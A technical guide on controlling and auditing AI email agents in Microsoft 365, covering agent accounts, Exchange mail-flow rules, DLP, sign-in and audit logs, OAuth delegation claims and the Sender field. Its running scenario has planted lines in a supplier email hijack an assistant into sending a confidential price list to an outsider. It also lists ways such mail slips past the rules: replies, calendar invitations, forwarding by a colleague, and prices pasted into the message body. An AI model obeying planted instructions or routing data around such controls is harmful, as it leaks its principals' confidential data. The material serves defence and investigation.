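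Microsoft's Scout appears to have sent email from the user's address. VPN Central's *Microsoft Unveils Scout, an Always-On AI Agent* describes a desktop application that helps with email once the user has connected it to Microsoft 365, and that asks for confirmation before sending, replying or forwarding. In this it resembles the assistants that work inside the user's mailbox. Microsoft also mentions optional modes in which Scout can take certain actions without approval at each step.

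Scout has since become Autopilot, as The Indian Express' *Microsoft revamps Copilot into AI ‘super app’ with coding tools, always-on agent* reported in September 2026. The article quoted Microsoft's Jared Spataro as saying that Autopilot has its own identity, memory, computer and workspace, and that people can mention it like a colleague. According to Mynavi News' *Microsoft、指示を待たずに仕事を進めるAI「Autopilot」* (2026), Microsoft began offering it on 17 November to customers in its early-access programme, starting with some in the United States. During set-up, Autopilot reads the past 30 days of mail, meetings, chats and files that the user can open, but does not send anything. Later it can follow up on email conversations, and the user can require it to ask before important actions.

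Colleagues can mention Autopilot, which suggests that it has an agent account, because Microsoft says that an agent identity alone cannot be mentioned in Teams. Even with an agent account, Autopilot might not send mail from its own mailbox, since it could use the on-behalf-of flow for the user's correspondence. Neither news report gives the sending address. Scout probably used the user's address, but it is unclear which address Autopilot uses. A customer in the preview could find out by having Autopilot send a message to an outside account.

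### Agents and mailboxes outside Microsoft

Many firms build agents on other companies' platforms, such as Amazon's AgentCore and Google's Vertex AI. Each platform may keep its own records of its agents, leaving a firm's administrators with several inventories. Microsoft is addressing this by automatically giving agents from connected platforms an Entra Agent ID. The rollout includes platforms from Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Microsoft expects to complete it in December 2026. A firm can then use Entra to apply access policies to these agents and withdraw their access, although the available features vary by platform.

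An identity on any of these platforms doesn't determine which address an agent's email comes from. An agent hosted by Amazon needs permission from Exchange Online to send from the firm's Microsoft mailboxes, or from Google to send through Gmail. If Ana connects it to her Gmail account, it sends as Ana, even if Amazon or Entra records a separate identity for it. A firm whose mail system has no special accounts for agents could create an ordinary user account for the assistant. That would give it an address, but the firm would have to protect the account's password, and the directory would not distinguish the assistant from the staff.

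Another option is to rent a mailbox made for agents. Nylas offers one called an Agent Account, which is unrelated to Microsoft's. The developer chooses an address on a verified domain or a Nylas trial domain. Nylas hosts the mailbox, and the agent reads and sends email through Nylas's programming interface. Unlike Microsoft's agent accounts, a Nylas mailbox can have a password, so a person can open it in Outlook or Apple Mail and see what the agent has received and sent.

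Nylas puts the mailbox's own address in the From field and says that its accounts cannot impersonate others. Its guide says that Nylas leaves a From value supplied by the developer unchanged. This probably refers to the display name, but a firm that relies on the restriction should test it. Firms can write rules that block messages to particular recipients and can limit how many messages each account sends per day. The free plan allows 20. An agent can also save its replies as drafts for a person to approve.

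With this arrangement the firm loses some of the protection of its existing mail system. The price list would leave through Nylas's servers, so the firm's own Exchange policies would not apply to it, and an administrator would have to recreate the necessary rules at Nylas. The firm would probably want to use a separate domain or subdomain, because incoming mail has to reach Nylas and a domain's published mail-server records apply to all of its addresses. This would also help protect the main domain's reputation. Nylas warns that all its agent mailboxes on a domain share one sender reputation, so if recipients report one assistant's messages as spam, mail from the others may be harder to deliver.

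## Mail-flow rules that apply to agents only

Ana emails suppliers every day, so her firm cannot block her from emailing outsiders, but it may want to block her AI assistant from doing so. An Exchange Online administrator can do this with a mail-flow rule only if the assistant's messages differ from Ana's in some way that the rule can test.

### How a mail-flow rule works

A mail-flow rule has conditions that select messages and actions that Exchange carries out on them. It can also have exceptions, which exempt some of the selected messages. Mail-flow rules act on messages in transit, according to Microsoft's *Mail flow rules (transport rules) in Exchange Online*, while Outlook's similar inbox rules act after delivery. Exchange's transport service applies mail-flow rules, along with other policies, before a message leaves the firm.

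Microsoft's *Mail flow rule conditions and exceptions (predicates) in Exchange Online* lists what a rule can test, including the sender, recipients, text, attachments and headers. Every condition has a matching exception with the same settings. A rule's actions can include rejecting a message, redirecting it to another address and adding a header. One rule cannot both reject and redirect the same message, according to Microsoft's *Mail flow rule actions in Exchange Online*, so the firm has to choose between sending the assistant's mail back and passing it to someone for review.

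A sender condition normally checks the From address, but an administrator can have it check the envelope address instead, or both. The ordinary recipient conditions apply to each recipient separately. If a rule rejects mail to outsiders and the assistant sends the price list to the outsider and one of Ana's colleagues, Exchange rejects only the outsider's copy.

### Why a rule cannot pick out unmarked mail sent as Ana

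If the assistant sends the price list as Ana through Microsoft Graph and adds no header of its own, the From field holds Ana's address, and normally so does the envelope. Rules that test the sender's groups or directory details check Ana's. The condition on the sender's IP address is unlikely to help, because it tests the last machine to handle a message before it reaches the service, and Exchange creates this message inside Ana's mailbox. The mail service receives the application's ID with the request, but none of the conditions Microsoft lists tests it.

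Any rule that stops this message would therefore also stop the same message from Ana. That may be acceptable if the rule is about the document. For example, the firm could reject all external mail with an attachment containing the words "confidential price list", whoever sends it. But Exchange scans only the first 150 kilobytes of an attachment when a rule searches it for a text pattern, and the assistant could avoid the rule by copying the prices into the body of the message.

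Microsoft can restrict which mail Copilot reads without restricting the user, even when Copilot has no separate identity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using email from outside the organisation as a source. Ana could still open the supplier's email herself, but Copilot would not use the lines planted in it. The rule is a sensible defence for staff who rarely need an AI system to read outside mail. It wouldn't suit Ana, whose assistant is there to answer suppliers, and it doesn't limit what an agent can send.

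### Headers that mark automated mail

Some software marks the messages it sends. Microsoft's Power Platform includes Power Automate, for building automated workflows, and Power Apps, for building small business applications. Both can send mail through a connector, a ready-made link to Outlook that adds headers to each message. Microsoft's *Email exfiltration controls for connectors* describes two of them. The x-ms-mail-application header names the product, and x-ms-mail-operation-type contains Send, Reply or Forward.

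Microsoft added the headers because Power Automate made it easy to get around the restrictions that Exchange administrators had placed on automatic forwarding, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *How to Block Email Forwarding from Power Automate* explains. The author tested a workflow that emailed an outside account whenever someone added an item to a list, and both headers were still on the message when it arrived.

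Microsoft's documented rule rejects outgoing mail if the first header contains "Microsoft Power Automate" and the second contains "Send" or "Forward". It doesn't cover "Reply". If an attacker wrote to Ana from their own address and planted a request for the prices, the assistant's reply would get past this rule. Office 365 for IT Pros uses a broader rule that does not test the type of operation. With one exemption, Ana's firm could write it like this:

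- **Apply if** the recipient is outside the organisation and the x-ms-mail-application header includes "Power Automate".
- **Except if** the x-ms-mail-application header includes the ID of the firm's order-confirmation workflow.
- **Action:** reject the message with the explanation "Automated workflows may not send email outside the firm."

The ID is a 32-character string that identifies one workflow. Microsoft describes it as part of a User-Agent header, but its samples show the User-Agent text inside the x-ms-mail-application header. Microsoft's *Outlook.com*, a reference page for a closely related connector, gives the same format. The exception should therefore test x-ms-mail-application, because an exception that tests a separate User-Agent header may never take effect.

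Rejecting messages can also create a mail loop. A reader of the Office 365 for IT Pros article reported that this happened when the rule notified the user, so the reader sent the blocked messages to quarantine instead. The reader did not explain the cause, but a likely one is a workflow that starts whenever mail arrives. The rejection notice would land in the mailbox and start the workflow again, which would send another message for Exchange to reject. Ana's assistant also responds to incoming mail, so the firm should test for this before using the rule.

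The rule covers automation in general, not just AI agents. A fixed reminder that a workflow emails to customers carries the same header as a workflow email written by a language model. Microsoft does not use these headers in GCC High and DoD, two of its clouds for US government work, so the rule would not block any email there.

The Microsoft reference lists Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom agents, among the products that can use the connector, but it gives header values only for Power Automate, Power Apps and Azure Logic Apps, another workflow product. Mail that a Copilot Studio agent sends by starting a Power Automate workflow should carry Power Automate's header. If the agent calls the connector directly, the value is uncertain, and an administrator can check it by sending a test message and reading its headers.

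Mail from assistants that don't use the connector, such as ChatGPT, won't carry the Power Platform headers, and presumably neither will mail from a workflow that calls Graph directly. A firm that builds its own assistant can have the software add a header such as x-firm-agent to every message, and write a rule that tests for it. Ordinary code should add the header rather than the language model, because a hijacked model could leave it out.

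### The agent account as sender

If the assistant sends from its own account, its address identifies it, so the firm needs no special header. For a single assistant, the rule can name purchasing-assistant@firm.example as the sender. A firm with many agents would do better to put their accounts in a group and write one rule for the group.

According to Microsoft, the Exchange condition "the sender is a member of" works with distribution groups, mail-enabled security groups and Microsoft 365 groups. Microsoft doesn't list ordinary security groups that have no email address. The rule editor's list of recipients doesn't show Microsoft 365 groups, so administrators have to type the group's email address and select Check names.

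A mail-flow rule might be able to use the All Agent Users group mentioned in Microsoft's guide to identities in Agent 365, but Microsoft doesn't give the group's type or say whether it has an email address. It is also unclear whether every agent account joins automatically, since an earlier version of the guide, which called the group "All Agentic Users", said only that accounts "may be added" to it. Entra's conditional access policies have an option called "All agent users", but these policies don't limit whom an agent can email.

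It is safer for the firm to make its own group. Entra can fill a dynamic group automatically, using a rule about accounts' directory details. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports a test in which a rule requiring the agentIdentityBlueprintId property to have a value matched an agent account but not a human member's account. A narrower rule selected agents made from one blueprint, which would let Ana's firm treat purchasing assistants differently from other agents.

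If the firm makes this a Microsoft 365 group, a mail-flow rule should accept it. The test covered group membership but not mail-flow rules, so an administrator should confirm this with a message from an agent account. The narrower version requires the blueprint's application ID. If an administrator enters the object ID, another identifier for the same blueprint, Entra shows no error and the group has no members, so the mail-flow rule would appear active but stop nothing.

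Dynamic groups also require enough Entra ID P1 licences to cover their users, and the firm would have to ask Microsoft whether agent accounts count as users. A distribution group with members added by hand avoids this licensing question, but someone has to remember to add each new agent.

With a group in place, the rule could be:

- **Apply if** the sender is a member of agents@firm.example and the recipient is outside the organisation.
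- **Except if** the recipient's domain is supplier.example.
- **Action:** reject the message with the explanation "Agents may write only to approved suppliers."

This lets the assistant answer the supplier but not send the price list to an unknown address. The administrator has to choose the exception carefully, because some of Microsoft's recipient exceptions exempt the whole message. With "any recipient address includes", a hijacked assistant could address the price list to the outsider and copy in the supplier, and both copies would go out. The exception "the recipient's domain is" should cover only the supplier's copy.

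A rule for agents can also be much stricter than staff would tolerate. For example, it could reject any external message an agent sends with an attachment that is one kilobyte or larger or that Exchange cannot inspect. The assistant could still copy prices into the text of a message to an approved supplier, but it could not attach whole files.

The firm might also want a DLP rule that recognises the price list and adds a header, and a mail-flow rule that blocks agents from sending messages with that header. Microsoft's *Best practices for configuring mail flow rules in Exchange Online* advises against chaining rules this way because Exchange applies mail-flow rules before DLP rules, so the header would not yet exist when the mail-flow rule ran.

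### What Agent 365 adds

Microsoft has published little about how to limit agents' email through Agent 365. In a preview page on using the product with Exchange Online, Microsoft tells administrators to "set external send and receive restrictions" under mail-flow controls, but gives no steps, default settings or numbers. It also advises them to compare their existing Exchange policies with those the agent needs. These restrictions may simply be ordinary mail-flow rules like the ones above.

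Agent 365 also has templates that apply a set of policies to an agent. According to Microsoft, the default template contains controls from Entra, SharePoint and Purview, the company's data protection product. Microsoft does not mention Exchange in its description, so the template may not limit an agent's outside mail.

Agent 365's policies do not cover agents created before Microsoft introduced registration unless a firm re-creates them. In March 2026, the research firm Gartner said that firms could not assign these agents an Agent ID retroactively, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft 365 E7 adds AI governance; prices draw critiques*. Mail-flow rules do not depend on an Agent ID, so a firm could still write a rule for an older agent with its own address or a recognisable header.

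A Microsoft limit designed to stop spam may also affect agent accounts. Microsoft's example of an agent address ends in onmicrosoft.com, the domain that every tenant receives by default. Organisations can send to only 100 external recipients in 24 hours from these domains, according to Techzine's *Microsoft limits onmicrosoft.com email to 100 external recipients per day*. The limit could interrupt an assistant that writes to many customers, but it would not stop a single email with the price list. It doesn't apply if the agent's address is in the firm's own domain.

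### Five messages under three arrangements

The table compares an assistant that sends unmarked mail as Ana, one that sends as Ana through Power Automate under the header rule, and one that has its own account under the sender rule. It applies when neither rule exempts the outsider and no other policy stops the message.

| Message | Sends as Ana, unmarked | Sends as Ana through Power Automate, with the header rule | Has its own account, with the sender rule |
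|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes to the outsider herself | Delivered | Delivered | Delivered |
| The assistant writes to the outsider as Ana | Delivered | Rejected | Delivered, if the assistant still has a way to send as Ana |
| The assistant writes to the outsider from its own account | Does not arise | Does not arise | Rejected |
| The assistant writes to a colleague, who forwards the mail to the outsider | Delivered | Delivered if the colleague forwards it by hand | Delivered if the colleague forwards it by hand |
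| The assistant sends the outsider a calendar invitation | Delivered | Probably delivered | Probably rejected |

The sender rule's main weakness, shown in the second row, is that it misses messages the assistant sends from Ana's address. This happens if the agent account has Send As rights over her mailbox or the assistant still uses the on-behalf-of flow for part of its work. The firm should remove the assistant's ability to send from Ana's mailbox when it gives the assistant its own account. If the assistant must write for Ana, Send on Behalf would be better than Send As, because an administrator could then try a rule that checks the Sender field for the agent's address.

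In the fourth row, the planted lines might contain instructions to send the price list to a colleague and ask him to pass it on. The assistant's message stays inside the firm, so neither rule applies. If the colleague agrees, he sends a new message from his own address. He might be more suspicious of a request from purchasing-assistant@firm.example than of one from Ana, but that depends on his judgement.

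When a mailbox forwards mail automatically, Microsoft says a rule tests the original sender's address, not the forwarder's. A message from the agent account should therefore still match the sender rule when a colleague's mailbox forwards it outside. It's unclear whether the Power Platform headers would survive forwarding, so the header rule might miss the forwarded copy. Microsoft also provides separate controls on automatic forwarding and a report that shows which users forward mail to outsiders.

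A hijacked assistant could also send the outsider the prices in the description of a calendar invitation, because the connector's action for creating an event has fields for attendees and text. Microsoft says that the connector marks "each sent email" and lists header values for sending, replying and forwarding, but does not mention events. The invitation may therefore lack the header that the rule relies on.

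The agent account has an advantage here because invitations still travel as email. In *Add the internetHeaders property to the Office.AppointmentCompose interface*, eugene_astafiev (2022) asked Microsoft to let Outlook add-ins put headers on appointments, and another forum user replied that invitees already get an email with headers. An invitation from the agent's own calendar should therefore carry the agent's address and match the sender rule. This is an inference, so a firm should test it by having the agent invite an outside account.

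### How exceptions weaken the rules

Both rules can work at first and weaken as the firm adds exceptions. For example, purchasing needs its assistant to write to a new supplier, then sales asks for a workflow that sends quotations. Each request may be reasonable, but an exception can allow much more than the task that prompted it.

Exempting a workflow by its ID covers every message it sends, to any recipient. If Ana's assistant runs in the exempt workflow, the header rule no longer protects the price list, even if the firm added the exemption only for routine order confirmations. The firm could instead exempt only the recipient addresses the workflow needs to write to. Microsoft also suggests using a unique sender address for exemptions. That works for a mailbox that only one workflow uses, but exempting Ana's address would exempt every Power Automate workflow that sends as Ana.

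Groups can create unintended exceptions. Suppose the firm blocks external mail from everyone except a Staff group, and Entra automatically adds every account of type Member to that group. *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* describes a test in which an agent account matched such a rule minutes after it was created. Ana's assistant could therefore be added to Staff and allowed to email outsiders.

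The remedy is to require agentIdentityBlueprintId to be null (no value). If an administrator writes an empty pair of quotation marks instead, the rule matches nobody. Entra would then empty the group, and the firm's employees could no longer email outsiders.

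## Finding out afterwards whether the person or the agent sent a message

Some messages will get past any rules a firm writes. Suppose the outsider has the price list, the From field contains Ana's address, and Ana says she didn't send it. The firm then has to check its logs to find out whether she or the agent did.

### An "invoice" email, traced back

In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber reconstructs Red Canary's example of the email to a chief financial officer, staging the incident in a test tenant. He used an agent identity called Agent001 to send the email from his own mailbox through the on-behalf-of flow. From the logs, it appears that he did this with PowerShell, a command-line tool, and that no language model was involved. He then worked backwards from the logs, as an investigator would.

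Exchange's entry for the email is in Purview. Its UserId field contains Graeber's address, and its AgentId field contains the agent identity's identifier. The entry also has the blueprint's identifier, the recipient, the subject line and the time, 15:27:05 UTC. This is enough to show that the email went out through an agent identity on Graeber's behalf, even though it left his mailbox under his address. An investigator who read only the UserId field would conclude that Graeber had sent it himself.

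The Exchange entry doesn't include the agent's name, and its IP address is misleading. Graeber fills these gaps from two other logs, which share identifiers with the Exchange entry.

| Log | What it adds | Fields that link it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange entry in Purview | User, agent identifier, recipient, subject and time | UniqueTokenId, ClientRequestId |
| Microsoft Graph activity log | The sendMail request, the IP address it came from and the token's permissions | SignInActivityId, ClientRequestId |
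| Entra's non-interactive user sign-in log | The agent's name and clues to the flow it used | UniqueTokenIdentifier |

The three token fields hold the same value, which identifies the access token. Software can use one token for many requests, so this value alone might match dozens of actions. ClientRequestId narrows the search to the request that sent this email.

The IP address in the Exchange entry, 40.126.23.26, belongs to Microsoft. Agent001 called Graph, which passed the request to Exchange, so Exchange presumably recorded the address of Microsoft's own server. Searching for other activity from that address would mislead Ana's firm. The Graph and sign-in entries both contain the address the request came from, 51.3.97.221. This is where the agent's software was running, which would not be Ana's desk if the assistant was hosted in a vendor's data centre.

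The shared identifiers are a safer way to match entries than their times, which can differ for the same token. The Graph entry lists 15:21:45 as the time when Entra issued the token, but the sign-in entry for that token is dated 15:26:45. Graeber's other two cases also have a gap of about five minutes. The gap is probably a deliberate allowance for computers whose clocks differ.

The Exchange entry also shows SaveToSentItems as false, so Graeber's Sent Items folder held no copy. If Ana's assistant sent the price list this way, the firm could still find the entry in Purview. The entry contains the message's subject and size, 2,790 bytes in Graeber's case, but not its text. To read the text, the firm would need the recipient's copy or an archive that stores outgoing mail in transit.

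A fourth record, in Entra's audit log, shows how the agent got permission. It records Graeber's consent at 15:06:23, about 21 minutes before the email. He consented to access_agent, a permission on the blueprint that lets agents made from it act for a user. The entry's consent type is AllPrincipals, which means the grant covered every user in the tenant. At Ana's firm, an administrator might have given such a grant months earlier, so the consent entry might not contain Ana's name.

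Graeber's case shows that a firm can attribute a message to an agent even when the message carries only the user's address. It was an easy test, though, because Graeber knew the answer in advance and had all the necessary logs.

### Telling the three flows apart

None of these entries has a field for the flow the agent used. Graeber had to run each flow himself and compare the resulting sign-in entries, and he offers these tests:

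| Flow | Sign-in log | agentType | agentSubjectType |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity working alone | Service principal sign-ins | agenticAppInstance | Not needed for the test |
| Agent account | Non-interactive user sign-ins | agenticAppInstance | agentIDuser |
| On behalf of a user | Non-interactive user sign-ins | agenticAppInstance | notAgentic |

In the last row, notAgentic describes the subject of the token, who is a human user, while agentType shows that an agent was acting. If an analyst at Ana's firm filtered out every sign-in with notAgentic in either field, the results would omit the assistant's sign-ins for Ana.

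Other logs are less consistent. In another part of the series, Graeber has an agent account post a suspicious link in Microsoft Teams. Teams marked the message on screen as coming from an agent, but Purview's entries for it have no agent field and look like those of any employee. Only the sign-in log showed that the account belonged to an agent. It is unclear whether Exchange has the same gap when an agent account sends email. A firm can avoid the problem by giving agents addresses that anyone reading the log will recognise, such as purchasing-assistant@firm.example, rather than names like MrRoboto4, which Graeber's agent had.

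An agent identity acting alone left a worse record. When Graeber used one to add a secret to a blueprint, Entra's audit log labelled the agent identity notAgentic and left its blueprint blank. Microsoft's documentation says to use the log's agentType field to tell whether an agent was involved, so anyone who trusted the label would have wrongly concluded that none was. The entry also had no identifier linking it directly to entries in the other logs, so Graeber had to match them by time and the agent's ID. He attributes the missing details to Agent ID being in preview at the time, so Microsoft may have fixed this since.

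Firms may also have to change their own monitoring. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing alerts and filters do not recognise the new agentType values. Agent sign-ins can appear in any of Entra's four sign-in logs, but the administration portal has an "Is Agent" filter that finds them.

### Ordinary apps and agents that use the browser

If Ana's assistant is an ordinary app with delegated access, it has no agent identity to log. Its sign-ins appear among the non-interactive sign-ins, which Microsoft defines as those that an app or part of the operating system performs for a user without asking the user to authenticate again. Much other software signs in this way too, and a mail program that renews its access in the background would fit the definition.

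The application ID helps more. In Graeber's Exchange entry, the ClientAppId field contains the agent identity's ID. For an ordinary app, it should contain the ID of the registered product. An entry with Ana's address and the ID of ChatGPT's mail app would be good evidence that the price list went out through ChatGPT and not Outlook.

The application ID recorded with a message would be weaker evidence that the agent decided to send it than that it was sent through the app. Some products let a user edit a draft and press Send in the same app that can also send by itself. Both kinds of message might leave under the same application ID, so the mail service's records would not distinguish them. To tell which had happened, a firm would need the vendor's record of the conversation between the user and the agent.

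An agent that operates Ana's browser or her desktop mail program leaves the least evidence, because the mail service logs only her account and her usual program. If it runs on her computer, the IP address is hers as well. Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* argues that agents working through legitimate user identities and trusted devices are a bigger risk than the agents registered in Entra.

An investigator would then have to look outside the mail system. The assistant may keep a history of its actions, and the computer may have records of which software was running. Timing could also help, for example if Ana was in a meeting without her laptop when the message went out, or if it was sent two seconds after the supplier's email arrived. These are only clues, so a firm might hesitate to discipline someone based on them.

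### Impersonation and delegation

Whether a log shows who sent a message, Ana or her assistant, depends largely on the token the assistant presents. Most mail services issue tokens under OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets users give software access to their accounts without sharing a password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how software can swap one token for another and distinguishes two results.

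With impersonation, the assistant gets a token that identifies only Ana. Some other part of the identity system may have information about the arrangement, but the standard does not require it. With delegation, the token also identifies the assistant.

A token contains labelled statements called claims. In a delegation token, the subject claim, sub, identifies the user, and an actor claim, act, identifies whoever is using the user's rights. Ana's assistant would present a token with ana@firm.example as the subject and its own identifier inside act. To get one, the software must submit proof of both identities. If it submits only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it submits both, the issuing service decides whether to include the actor.

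The actor claim can also record a chain of agents. Suppose Ana's assistant passes the job to a second agent that specialises in sending mail. The mailing agent becomes the current actor, and the assistant appears inside its act claim as an earlier actor. Jones and colleagues require services to ignore earlier actors when deciding whether to allow a request. The earlier actors are included as a history, which an investigator can use if the mail service logs it.

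Entra makes the same distinction with different claims. According to Microsoft, a token for an agent acting on Ana's behalf has her identifier in the oid claim and the agent identity's in azp or appid, depending on the token's version. The xms_act_fct claim contains 11, which marks the actor as an agent identity. With an agent account, oid contains the account's identifier, and xms_sub_fct contains 13, which marks the subject as an agent's user account. Vasilevitzky and Elkabas, who decoded an agent account's token for the security company Semperis, also found the account in oid and the agent identity in appid.

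The token's identity type is "user" for both agent accounts and humans, so a service that checks only the type will log the agent as a person. Microsoft tells services to read the additional claims, but each service has to do so, and the Teams entries suggest that not all of Microsoft's own logs use them.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) criticises the common practice of working out the actor from the application's ID. This fails when one registered application stands for several agents, when a request passes through an intermediate service, or when a token crosses from one organisation to another. The first problem applies to an assistant that every employee uses through the same product. Entra gives each agent identity its own ID, which avoids the problem only if the firm creates a separate identity for each assistant. If the whole purchasing department shares one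 agent identity, the log will identify the right user but only the shared agent.

McGuinness proposes a standard form for the actor claim, with a label that shows whether the actor is, for example, an AI agent or an ordinary program. The proposal is one person's draft that the IETF has not endorsed, and it was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed. Auth0, which sells sign-in services to developers, has already adopted it and puts the agent in the act claim when a user is the subject.

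Dissanayaka and Senarath (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, proposed identifying the agent earlier, when the user consents, so that Ana would approve a particular assistant and not just a product. Their draft expired in February 2026. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), a group that includes people from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, argue in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* for applying existing standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. Until vendors agree on how to record the actor, a firm that uses several agent platforms will have to learn each one's method.

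### Blaming the wrong party

An investigation can go wrong if the firm holds Ana responsible for something the assistant did, or if Ana blames the assistant for something she did.

Ana's position is worst if the assistant works in her browser, because she has to prove that she didn't send the message. An ordinary app leaves its application ID, which helps her if somebody looks for it. An agent identity helps her most, because the Exchange entry should contain the agent's identifier next to her address. A manager who sees only the email or a report that lists messages by user could still blame her. South warns of such gaps in accountability when agents act indistinguishably from their users.

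The reverse case, in which a human owner denies responsibility for what an agent did, is harder. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) calls this repudiation and lists it among the threats that an identity system for agents should address. Suppose Ana sold the price list to the outsider and now says that a planted instruction hijacked her assistant. How well an investigator can check her story against the logs depends on how she did it.

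If she sent the message herself from Outlook, the Exchange entry should have no agent identifier, and the firm can reject her explanation, provided the assistant has no other way of sending, such as through her browser. If she told the assistant to send the price list, the logs will look exactly as they would after a hijacking, because the same agent identity used the same kind of token to make the same request. She could even plant the instructions herself by writing to her work address from a private account. The email that appeared to come from the supplier would then really contain planted instructions, and the firm would have to find out who had sent it.

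Someone else could also send email under the agent's identity. In Graeber's own test, the logs attribute the email to Agent001, although a person apparently typed the commands. An agent identifier in a log entry shows whose credentials the software used, but not whether a language model chose to send the message. The text describing the calling program did contain the word PowerShell, which would be unusual for a mail assistant, but the caller supplies that text, so a careful person could change it.

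Ramil and colleagues suggest cryptographically linking each agent to a responsible human, whose authorisation expires after a set time. They designed this for open networks where agents and people share no administrator. A firm with a company directory can already record who authorised an agent. In Ana's case, either kind of record would prove that she let the assistant act for her, but would not show whether she asked for this particular email.

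### The sponsor

Somebody has to answer for an agent whatever the logs show. In Microsoft Entra that person is the sponsor, who can explain what the agent is for and decides whether it should keep its access. The owner has a separate, technical role. Graeber describes owners as the people who manage an agent's lifecycle, and warns that anyone who takes over an owner's account can authenticate as the agent and tamper with it.

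In an investigation, an owner is a possible suspect because an owner can send mail in the agent's name. A sponsor with no technical rights over the agent cannot do this, and is in a better position to ask what happened. It would be a mistake for Ana to sponsor her own assistant, since she would be both answering for the agent and disputing its actions. The head of purchasing would be a better choice.

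It is easy to confuse an agent's sponsor with the author of its messages. A sponsor who approved the assistant last year did not approve the email with the price list, and may never have heard of the supplier. It is fair to ask the sponsor why the assistant had access to confidential prices, and whether anyone had reviewed that access since.

None of the log entries that Graeber reproduces has a field for the sponsor. The investigator has to look up the agent identity in the directory, which shows the current sponsor. If the sponsor has changed since the email went out, or someone has deleted the agent, the firm will need an older record. It would be sensible to keep a dated list of agents and their sponsors outside the directory.

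### What made the agent send it

The logs so far record the request to send, but not the text that led to it. The firm may therefore know that Ana's assistant sent the price list to the outsider through Graph at 10:14 without knowing whether Ana told it to, the supplier's planted lines prompted it, or the language model made a mistake.

Exchange can supply part of the answer, because it can log which messages a program opened. If the assistant opened the supplier's email a few seconds before it sent the price list, the email becomes a strong suspect. But an assistant may read forty messages in a morning, and the log can't show which of them influenced it. Whoever runs the assistant would have to keep further records:

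- the full input to the language model, including Ana's instructions and the text of every email and file it read, with their message identifiers
- the model's output, and the exact recipient, text and attachment that it passed to the sending code
- whether the assistant asked for approval, what the preview showed and who accepted it
- the ClientRequestId of the call to Graph, so that an investigator can match the assistant's records to the mail logs

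Of these, the ClientRequestId takes the least effort to keep, but developers can easily overlook it. Without it, the investigator has to match the two sets of records by time.

These records should be stored where the assistant cannot change them, because a hijacked assistant that can delete email might also delete its own history. They will contain confidential correspondence, so the firm has to restrict who can read them and decide how long to keep them. If the assistant comes from an outside vendor, the firm may not be able to get such records at all. A conversation history on Ana's screen may show the assistant's actions without the full text that the model received.

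Even a complete record leaves some doubt about whether the assistant followed Ana's instructions or the supplier's text, because the model's output may not show which. The firm could test this by giving the assistant the same input in a test mailbox, with and without the planted lines. Language models can respond differently to the same input, so the firm would need to run each version several times. If the assistant sends the price list only when the lines are present, Ana has a good defence.

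### How long the evidence lasts

Under the terms Microsoft published in 2025, Entra kept sign-in logs for 30 days for customers with a paid Entra licence and seven days for everyone else. Purview kept standard audit entries for 180 days, and more expensive licences extended this to a year for Exchange entries. Firms should check the current terms for their own licence.

If the firm discovers two months later that a competitor has its prices, the Exchange entry should still exist, with Ana's address and the agent's identifier. The sign-in entry, which showed which flow the agent had used, will be gone. If someone has since deleted the agent identity, its identifier may be hard to connect to Ana's assistant.

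To use the Graph activity log, which held the true IP address in Graeber's case, a firm needs a paid Entra licence, and an administrator has to set up an export in advance. The firm can export sign-in logs to the same place and keep them for longer, but it has to select each category. Sign-ins by agent identities working alone are in the service principal category, which administrators can easily miss because the export does not include it by default.

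A firm can test in advance whether it will be able to tell if a person or an agent sent a message. Someone has an agent send a harmless message, waits six weeks, and then asks a colleague who doesn't know about the test to work out who sent the message and how.

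## Telling the recipient that an agent wrote

The logs that identify Ana's assistant stay inside her firm, so recipients can learn about the agent only from the message itself. One existing email field could carry some of that information, and in June 2026 two Google employees proposed two new fields.

### The secretary's field

The email standard's example of when to use the Sender field is a secretary who sends a message that someone else wrote. According to *Re: Need for secured email delegation workflow* (2017), a message to an IETF mailing list, RFC 733, an early email standard, separated Sender from From because of this case. The writer adds that nobody has specified a way to authenticate the Sender field, and doubts that anyone knows how to do it at scale. The receiving server therefore has to trust the sending organisation to fill in the field honestly.

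Exchange Online shows the recipient that a secretary sent the message only under the Send on Behalf permission, not under Send As. When a colleague uses Send on Behalf for a group address, the recipient sees the colleague's name followed by "on behalf of" and the group's name, according to Microsoft's *Manage permissions for recipients in Exchange Online*.

An administrator could presumably give an agent account the same permission over Ana's mailbox. The outsider would then see that the price list came from "Purchasing Assistant on behalf of Ana". This is probably the clearest notice a firm can give with Exchange's existing permissions, but it works only if the account's name shows that it belongs to an agent. If the firm named the account Maria Lopez, the outsider would assume Ana had a human secretary.

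Replies go to the From address by default, even when the Sender field names an assistant, so the supplier's answer would reach Ana even if her assistant had sent the message. The author can suggest a different address in the Reply-To field. An assistant that writes from its own address could use this field to direct answers to Ana, so nobody at the firm would have to watch the assistant's mailbox.

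If the assistant also wrote the text, its address arguably belongs in From, which Resnick's standard reserves for authors. The standard allows several authors in From if Sender identifies the one who transmitted the message, so a reply that Ana and her assistant wrote together could list both. Such messages are rare, though, and a firm would have to test whether its correspondents' mail systems accept them.

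Recipients may not see the Sender field, because each mail program decides what to display. Around 2004, a user called floeff asked the developers of the mail program Thunderbird to show it, in *Sender: header should be shown as "On behalf of"*. The user's example reversed the fields, putting the secretary in From and the boss in Sender, so the distinction was evidently not obvious even to someone who wanted the field shown.

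### Whether Sender already covers AI assistants

In August 2025, participants on an IETF mailing list about structured email, which is email laid out for software to process, discussed how AI agents should appear in messages. Adam Sobieski wanted a way to reach another person's agent by email, for example to arrange a meeting between their users. He considered new headers such as From-Agent and To-Agent, and later one called Attention, modelled on the "ATTN:" line on an envelope. The Attention header could name a person, an agent or a role.

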